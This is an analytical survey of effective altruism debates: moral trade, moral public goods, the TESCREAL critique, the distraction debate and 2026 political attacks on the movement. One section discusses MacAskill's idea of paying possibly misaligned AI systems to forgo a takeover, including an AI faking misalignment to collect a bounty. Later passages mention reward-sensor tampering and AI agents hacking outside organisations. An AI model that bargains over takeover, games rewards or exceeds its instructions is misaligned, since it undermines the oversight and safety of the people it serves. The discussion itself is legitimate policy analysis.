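People who disagree about values can also bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to poor people abroad but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Paul gives up little and gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor, while Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering. Both think the world is better as a result, though neither has changed the other's mind.

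People with opposed views can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then see the two original gifts as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. Each would prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own cause.

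Ord thinks a lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which she could check occasionally. She also has to believe that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know that. Consequentialists have a particular problem, because under most versions of their theory they should break a promise if doing so would produce a better outcome and nobody would punish them. This gives them another reason to want a reputation for honesty.

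Organised moral trade has a short history. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could swap with a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, apparently over unresolved legal questions. Ord also warns that trade could reward bad behaviour. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A trade can make things worse in the view of people who took no part in it.

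### Altruists who fear a large future

Suffering-focused altruists think preventing intense suffering should take priority. Many longtermists want humanity to survive and spread because the future could contain a vast number of happy lives. Suffering-focused altruists may worry more that it could contain suffering on an enormous scale, a danger they call an "s-risk".

*Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) nevertheless argues for working with people who want a large future. Two factions that fight for complete victory might each achieve little, while a compromise might give each 80% of what it wants. The 80% figure is illustrative, and the argument works only if the factions' aims are partly compatible. They seem to be, since nearly everyone wants to avoid the worst s-risks. Longtermists could, for example, do more to prevent cruel futures, and suffering-focused altruists could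 in return support work on making AI controllable.

Vinding also favors cooperation because he thinks the most worrying s-risks would probably come from powerful agents acting out of hatred or revenge. Altruists who provoke others needlessly could add to that hostility, and someone might even attack what the altruists care about to hurt them. His sources include Tobias Baumann's work on risk factors for s-risks and Baumann's essay *Common ground for longtermists*.

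Vinding accepts that cooperation can go too far, because some opponents are aggressive and a wish to fit in can lead altruists to give up too much. But he thinks people are also biased against compromise, because attacking outsiders is a way to show loyalty to one's own group.

Such disagreements may not disappear as people learn more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. People who agree on them may still want very different futures, so Forethought expects only limited moral convergence.

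### Moral public goods

People who mostly want different things may still all care a little about the same cause. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people value for moral reasons, such as poverty relief or animal welfare. It examines how people might pay for such goods after an intelligence explosion.

In one thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 0.001. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets 1. If everyone chooses civilisations, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000. Everyone is much better off by her own standards, even though nobody has become less selfish.

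But each person would do slightly better by keeping her simulations while the others paid for civilisations, which would get her about 1,001. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 1. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts good enough to solve this free-rider problem, but concluded that the problem is surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Governments can solve the problem by taxing everyone, though this also makes some people pay for goods they don't value.

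Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. A dictator who owned every galaxy would choose simulations, because they would have nobody to trade with. In the example, the bargain is worthwhile only if more than a thousand people take part. If people valued their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, more than five billion people would have to take part.

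The result depends on what people want. Today many people seem to spend a roughly fixed share of their resources on helping others, and they wouldn't spend more if coordination made helping cheaper. Under some other assumptions, spreading resources more widely even reduces spending on shared goods. People might also agree on a shared good that is worthless or cruel.

Forethought discusses a more speculative way to prevent free-riding, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many agents who reason as you do, your decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. If you keep your money, they probably will as well, so you cannot expect to free-ride on them. This works only for people who accept such evidence as a reason to act and believe that enough similar agents exist.

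### Deals with AI systems

MacAskill would also bargain with AI systems that may be misaligned. In his interview with Wiblin, he considers a period when an AI might try to take over the world but could easily fail. The AI might then accept a smaller but certain reward instead. He compares this with rich democracies, where he thinks rebellions are rare partly because people have comfortable lives to lose.

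He suggests giving AI systems some income or resources of their own and paying them for things people want. A developer might offer $1 million to any system that can show it is misaligned, or reward systems for evidence about other systems. The developer could also pay a misaligned system for work it would otherwise refuse to do.

The payment an AI would accept to give up a takeover attempt depends on its attitude to risk. MacAskill supposes that the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars and that a takeover has a 50% chance of success. An AI that values every extra dollar equally would want more than $500 trillion. An AI that values each tenfold increase in its wealth equally, and would have only $1 left after a failed takeover, would accept anything above about $32 million. He therefore proposes training AI systems to prefer safe, modest gains. Deals could also work earlier,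 when an AI has almost no chance of success, but an AI that is certain to win has little reason to bargain.

An AI would also have to believe the offer. People who sign a contract can go to court, but an AI has no such right, and a company might lose interest in paying once it had the information it wanted. MacAskill suggests setting up nonprofits to keep the promises. He cites cryonics, in which organisations preserve people's bodies after death and have to keep commitments to customers who can no longer enforce them.

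Developers often test AI systems in artificial situations, so a system that receives a sincere offer of $1 million for confessing may suspect that the offer is a test. One idea is an "honesty string", a phrase that companies promise never to use deceptively. But a system would learn about that promise from information its developer controls, and one company could make the phrase worthless by misusing it. MacAskill thinks people can largely overcome both problems, but the legal institutions such deals would need do not yet exist.

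The bounty could create a new form of the perverse incentives that worry Ord, because an AI that wanted the money might pretend to be misaligned. Developers would therefore have to pay only for evidence they could check, such as a hidden behaviour they could reproduce.

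## The objection that distant risks displace present harms

Effective altruists who want to bargain with rival companies, or with future AI systems, have already decided that AI's future dangers deserve much of their effort. Many AI ethics researchers and critics on the political left disagree, and would rather work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, and the exploitation of poorly paid workers who prepare data for AI companies.

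Their objection combines three claims. The historical claim is that longtermism descends from transhumanism and eugenics. The moral claim is that longtermists favour people who may never exist over poor people who are alive now. The causal claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms. Each could be true even if the others were false.

### The TESCREAL argument

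Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years as a longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and the Extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses us. Modern cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe.

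In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live discussion, Torres explains that they needed a short name because the same people kept appearing under several of these headings. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

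*First Monday* published their paper in April 2024. Its central claim, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's institute, DAIR, is that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Early eugenicists encouraged people with "desirable" traits to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. Later, genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two periods. Globaia's guide to the paper traces the link to Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, and dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. Defenders of transhumanism call the modern version "liberal" because individuals would choose their own enhancements, but Torres doubts that it would stay voluntary.

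Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists other features that Gebru and Torres think the ideologies share. On their account, followers of these ideologies expect either paradise or apocalypse. Many are preoccupied with IQ, and some cite Charles Murray, whose work Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. Billionaires also support the ideologies and have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

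The paper also argues that trying to build AGI is harmful in itself. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. A hospital that buys software to find tumours in X-rays can check the software's results against confirmed diagnoses. Nobody can design an equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list all its uses.

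Gebru and Torres add that training such systems uses a great deal of energy and requires datasets too large for their builders to document properly. They say companies describe the systems as if they were human, which makes it easier to avoid responsibility for how they treat workers and users. Companies also call their work "AI safety" so they can present themselves as protectors of humanity while they release unsafe products. Gebru and Torres think marginalised groups bear most of these harms, and they want developers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

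This part of the argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and better alignment research would not fully answer it. It is a strong objection to any company that calls a general system safe for every use, but a weaker reason to give up on testing, since developers can still check such a system for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. MIRI researchers have also proposed a treaty to stop companies from building superintelligence, though mainly because they expect people to lose control of it.

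### What the history shows

Gleiberman (2023) makes a more detailed historical argument in the University of Antwerp working paper *Effective Altruism*, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her evidence includes a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", promise to make new technologies safe, and support fair access to them.

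Gleiberman thinks they then presented their aims as humanitarian in two ways. Some presented the technologies as a way to save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, told donors that the singularity was the most effective way to turn money into good for the greatest number of people. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, argued that curing ageing would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving.

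In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that settling the surrounding galaxies one second sooner would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional lives. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care most about preventing extinction, because it would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Gleiberman points out that people could now warn about AI and still want to build it. She calls this "inoculation", admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from critics.

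These documents show that transhumanists were using the language of cost-effectiveness and existential risk years before effective altruism had a name. There were also personal links, such as the paper Ord published with Bostrom in 2006, three years before he helped launch Giving What We Can.

But the Trojan horse claim requires people who hid their purpose, and Gleiberman infers that purpose largely from the similarity between the two agendas. Much of the movement's history does not fit the claim. GiveWell's founders came from finance, and most members in the 2014 survey supported work on global poverty. Longtermist causes still received only a minority of the movement's funding in 2022, which would be odd if poverty were only a cover. More likely, people with transhumanist ideas joined early and persuaded many others.

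Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything, since it covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Torres replies, in effect, that both groups imagine the same digital, spacefaring future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. That may be true of Bostrom and some technology executives, but it poorly describes someone who joined effective altruism to buy bednets. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AI do not share these ideologies, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

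Even if longtermism were shown to descend from eugenics, that would not make it false. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped to invent correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. The history gives longtermists a reason to look for prejudices they may have inherited, for instance in how they talk about intelligence, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous or how much future people matter.

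### Future people and the living poor

In the Radical Philosophy essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) objects that longtermists let the number of possible future people outweigh today's moral problems. Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of AI safety with bednets illustrates this. A donor who trusts even their lowest estimate for AI safety, and moves $1 million there from bednets, leaves about 250 people to die of malaria, most of them young children, for the sake of people who will mostly live after 2100.

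Crary gives a disturbing example from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally prioritise worse-off countries. Crary replies that Beckstead has not disavowed the reasoning. The example matters because someone with no prejudice against the poor could reach the same conclusion by judging each life by its effects on the far future.

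Crary also criticises Ord and MacAskill for treating climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to cause extinction, even though it is already killing people and does the most damage to racialised and Indigenous groups. Longtermists could answer that climate work already has far more money, so an extra dollar probably achieves less there. That is a reasonable argument about where to donate next, but it does not answer Crary's complaint that Ord and MacAskill rank disasters by whether humanity survives them.

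Crary would still object to effective altruism if it dropped longtermism. Singer prefers to help people escape poverty and get an education, since this is worth doing whether or not we live at a turning point in history. Crary thinks his approach shares longtermism's basic fault, because people who add up well-being from a detached viewpoint cannot recognise injustice. A charity can count the lives its bednets save, for example, without asking who profits from the country's poverty. She also thinks wealthy foundations have too much power over public life, a problem that would remain whatever they funded.

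AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, has a more moderate position. It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out its three main criticisms of longtermist and effective altruist reasoning:

- **Determinism.** People who treat AGI as inevitable ask how to align it, when citizens should first decide whether they want it and under what conditions.
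- **False precision.** A survey of experts' guesses about an unprecedented technology looks like data, but it is nothing like the measured frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses.
- **An illusion of neutrality.** Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so making it the priority looks impartial. But dignity and rights are hard to put into an expected-value calculation, and therefore tend to lose.

Loi and colleagues say that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory complement each other. They think this stops being true once advocates of work on future harms multiply its benefits by all future generations, because no present harm can then count for as much.

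That is a fair description of strong longtermism, so the conflict in the moral claim is real, and strong longtermists have to defend their side of it.

The objection applies to far fewer people than the critics suggest. Many effective altruists give AI priority without being longtermists, and those who expect AI to become dangerous soon may be trying to protect the same poor people Crary has in mind. The charge of determinism also fits some targets better than others. Loi and colleagues quote Altman, who said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but they also criticise MacAskill, who has argued for slowing AI down.

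### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They had some reason to worry, since the risk of extinction had by then come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the Nature editorial.

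Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

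Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

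The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
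| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. In Study 1, the headlines also led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

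The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which was less than 5% of the scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger, but participants in that study rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. A small distraction effect remains possible.

The experiments also have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants saw five headlines once, while politicians and journalists have heard the argument for years. People can also rate two dangers as equally serious, but a minister who has time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the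 effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### Laws, research and money

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. They broke the argument that it does into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and laws that do the same. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

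Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They noted that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and had vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI had covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Britain's 2023 AI summit had emphasised existential risk, but public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown.

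They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs were possible. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a sceptic may want to check their choice of examples. The examples show that politicians did not abandon present harms, but not how much more they would have done about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

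Experts' concerns also remain varied. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who chose from 24 risks the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentrated power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). These answers give little sign that one fear has displaced the rest, although a five-year horizon probably favours harms that have already begun.

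The complaint is more plausible within AI research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the widespread emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose well-founded goals. Gebru says from experience that a decade ago people in the field could laugh at talk of superintelligence and avoid those who believed in it, but that believers are now at the forefront of funding, and she feels they prevent her from doing her job. TIME's profile of her describes part of that job as investigating the industry's dependence on precarious workers, many of them in poor countries. But this evidence concerns the pursuit of AGI, which companies also have commercial reasons for, and does not show that warnings about extinction caused the harm.

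Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research as evidence that resources have moved. They do not show that research on bias or surveillance would otherwise have received the money. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so those causes are more likely to have lost funding.

Displacement is clearest within the effective altruism movement. When 80,000 Hours turned to AGI, it knew that other causes would be left more neglected, and most members who had changed their main cause by 2019 had moved away from global poverty. The movement still funds global health on a large scale, but some people and money that would have gone to helping poor people alive today have gone to AI, as Crary feared. There is much less support for the broader claim that fear of extinction has deprived victims of biased or intrusive AI of protection.

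### Measures that serve both concerns

Some precautions would reduce both present and future harms. An essay in TIME gives independent audits as an example. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might also detect an AI system escaping human control. The same essay recommends human oversight of critical decisions, which could protect a welfare claimant today and prevent a military disaster later.

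Researchers from both camps have noticed the overlap between present harms and distant risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* dismisses the fear of superintelligence but warns that a flawed, fairly unintelligent system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions. It argues that work on present concerns would also counter longer-term dangers. From within the study of existential risk, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways in which today's AI could increase the danger from other sources. AlgorithmWatch describes one possible route, in which human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect such chains because they are hard to model, but concede that this needs empirical research.

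Shared institutions would still have to divide their time. An auditor who spends a week checking whether a model can help someone make a virus cannot use that week to check whether it rejects qualified women for jobs. Other measures help with only one of the problems. Better pay for data workers would not stop a misaligned system, and limiting the size of new training runs would not help someone an existing system has wrongly flagged for fraud.

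## The objection that the movement exaggerates danger to gain control

AI ethics researchers want governments to regulate the AI that companies already sell. Many investors and officials in the Trump administration want less regulation. Their complaint about talk of extinction is instead that effective altruists exaggerate the danger, and that the fear benefits a small group of activists, a few large companies, and China.

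### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He claimed that slowing AI down would result in deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing them is a form of murder. Effective altruists cannot easily dismiss this, because Singer also holds us responsible for deaths we could have prevented.

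About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive should still accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.375 points. Waiting a year would also leave people about 2% poorer in every later year if AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 4% a year.

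Andreessen thinks there is almost no risk to weigh against these losses. In an earlier essay he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no wants. But Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its own reward sensor requires only that the system be good at maximising a number, whether or not it is alive.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an online movement that began in 2022 and named itself in mockery of effective altruism. Its followers want technology to advance as fast as possible, and trust competition between many developers more than any central authority. Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that they expect faster progress to spread human consciousness across the galaxy. Many longtermists hope for this too, but think that moving too fast could prevent it.

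Accelerationists also object to who would be in charge. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports for the news agency EFE that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sankar argued that both involve a vanguard claiming special knowledge, either of where history was bound to go or of humanity's probable future, and that both conclude a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

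Sankar's comparison reflects a real danger in expected-value reasoning. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any restriction, and ordinary citizens cannot check the probability. However, people who give a 10% chance of disaster admit that they may be wrong, which Leninists did not, and most of them are asking legislatures to act. Some accelerationists are more certain about the future. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs his technology council, said that trying to stop technology is "like ordering the tides to stop". Smith (2026) calls this view technological determinism in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*.

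Sacks is best known for the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for instance by using it to keep out competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) quotes him on a "doomer industrial complex" with a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Andreessen had earlier made a subtler version, using an analogy with Prohibition. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was sinful, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold alcohol illegally. On this account, effective altruists can be sincere and still help large AI companies get rid of smaller ones.

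The administration's main public argument is about China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) explains that officials expect the safety agenda to put the United States at risk of falling behind. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) add the domestic worry that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares have pushed up.

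### From a contract dispute to a campaign

In 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former defence official who accused Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, of placing fellow "doomsayers" in government. The evidence was a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that even junior government posts could carry great influence. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

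In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million contract and label the company a supply chain risk. He called effective altruism's rhetoric "sanctimonious" and said it was meant to force the military into submission. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* argued that effective altruists believe their moral calculations entitle them to overrule elected governments. It also noted that Anthropic had just loosened its safety policy for commercial reasons.

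This is probably the best example for critics who fear rule by a small group, because a private company was deciding what a democratic government could do with an important technology. But suppliers often set conditions in contracts, and the government could buy from another company. The worry would be much stronger if only one company could supply such models.

The wider campaign began in September. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". AFP reported that his post got more than 100 million views. Singer writes that Coxon said Anthropic's researchers thought AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published his call for a slower pace.

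Trump rejected it on Monday 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hours later he phoned in to a live event of Sacks's podcast "All-In", where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

By the next day the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer at first took the post for satire. It came from the account of the department's research and engineering office, which Emil Michael runs. On Fox News, Michael said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He also said there was a coordinated campaign to scare people into irrational decisions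 that would benefit established companies.

In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The New York Post called them "woke elitists" and a "wacky cult", and Fox News and The Free Press also ran critical stories. Another New York Post story was about the love life of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and barely discussed his arguments about AI. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult", and its evidence includes a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing wild predators could reduce animal suffering.

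A memo against the movement began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported on it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, and Singer gives its title as an opposition research file on effective altruism. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. The memo also covers abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, but does not directly connect Dario Amodei with the first three.

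The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and hypothetical future people over the living. The charge about foreigners reflects a real disagreement, since effective altruists do give strangers abroad the same weight as fellow citizens, and a nationalist can reasonably reject that. The charge about future people describes the membership poorly, because members are divided over longtermism.

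The attacks did not obviously reassure the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they say hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. Coxon's warning and a series of hacking incidents reached the public at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the campaign contributed to that hostility.

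### The Stanford Review's evidence of coordination

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have found a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. On its account, they used three events to build that support: OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July, the employees' open letter, and Coxon's resignation. It supports the claim with several kinds of evidence:

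| Kind of evidence | An example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Coefficient Giving is a large donor to Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack with METR | Redwood depends partly on a funder that worries about AI |
| Past jobs | Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the letter, used to work at Longview Philanthropy | He has worked inside the movement |
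| Forum accounts | METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has had an EA Forum account since 2014 | She has long been interested in the movement |
| Personal ties | Ajeya Cotra, an author of the investigation, is married to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano | Two people in the same field know each other well |
| Political donations | Steven Adler of Guidelight gave to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds | He and Anthropic have some political aims in common |
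| Timing | The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread | Coxon arranged publicity in advance |

Some of the links are weaker than they look. The Review describes the Future of Life Institute as founded and led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was one of several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its most prominent leader. The Review also calls Jason Crawford, for whose institute Adler once worked, a fellow effective altruist. But Crawford is best known for promoting faster technological progress, so he is unlikely to be part of a plot to slow it down.

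The Review also misdescribes the employees' request for pacing tools as a call to slow down, and Altman's and Musk's partial agreement with Amodei as an endorsement of his essay.

Even if every link were accurate, shared funding would be weak evidence of a secret plan, because we would expect to find it without one. Few donors paid for AI safety research in its early years, so most organisations in the field share some donors. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding such links if the groups planned a campaign together, and a 90% chance if they only work in the same small field. Someone who initially thought a joint plan 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 10.5% after finding the links. To show coordination, the Review would need messages between the groups, a shared plan, or grants that required recipients to support a slowdown.

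The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence, because an interview appeared 18 minutes before his resignation thread, which would not happen by chance. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, another group that supported the letter. Coxon evidently planned his departure with the press, and some activists may have known about it. People who resign in protest often do this, and it has no bearing on whether he was right. His publicity plans also could not have caused the July attack, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves.

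Shared funding also matters because if METR, Redwood and the letter's organisers all learned about AI risk from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Readers may also want to know who started a campaign before they judge how much support it has. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a campaign against unrestricted AI that appeals to Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and got its early funding from Open Philanthropy. Voters who thought conservatives had started the campaign independently would have been misled, even if everything it published was sincere.

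The same method would produce a network on the other side. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, where Sankar works. Sacks wrote for the Review as a student and has invested in Palantir. These links don't show that Sacks or Sankar commissioned the article.

### How the movement and Anthropic replied

Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, answered the slogan on 20 October. He pointed out that donations to GiveWell's recommended charities should save more than 340,000 lives, whereas the administration's cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He gave the donations as $1.4 billion rather than the $2.6 billion in his newspaper column. The lower figure would reduce the cost per life to about $4,100 but does not affect his comparison.

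Singer argued that the movement had been right about AI. A decade ago it warned that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the whole subject a hoax, but it is weaker support for the prediction of human extinction, since a system can exceed its instructions without being able to kill everyone or trying to. Singer says he is not an "AI doomer".

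He also objected that the memo's author dug up his most controversial views on unrelated ethical questions without showing that they influenced the movement. But his own attacks on Trump's approval ratings and tax cuts are equally irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous.

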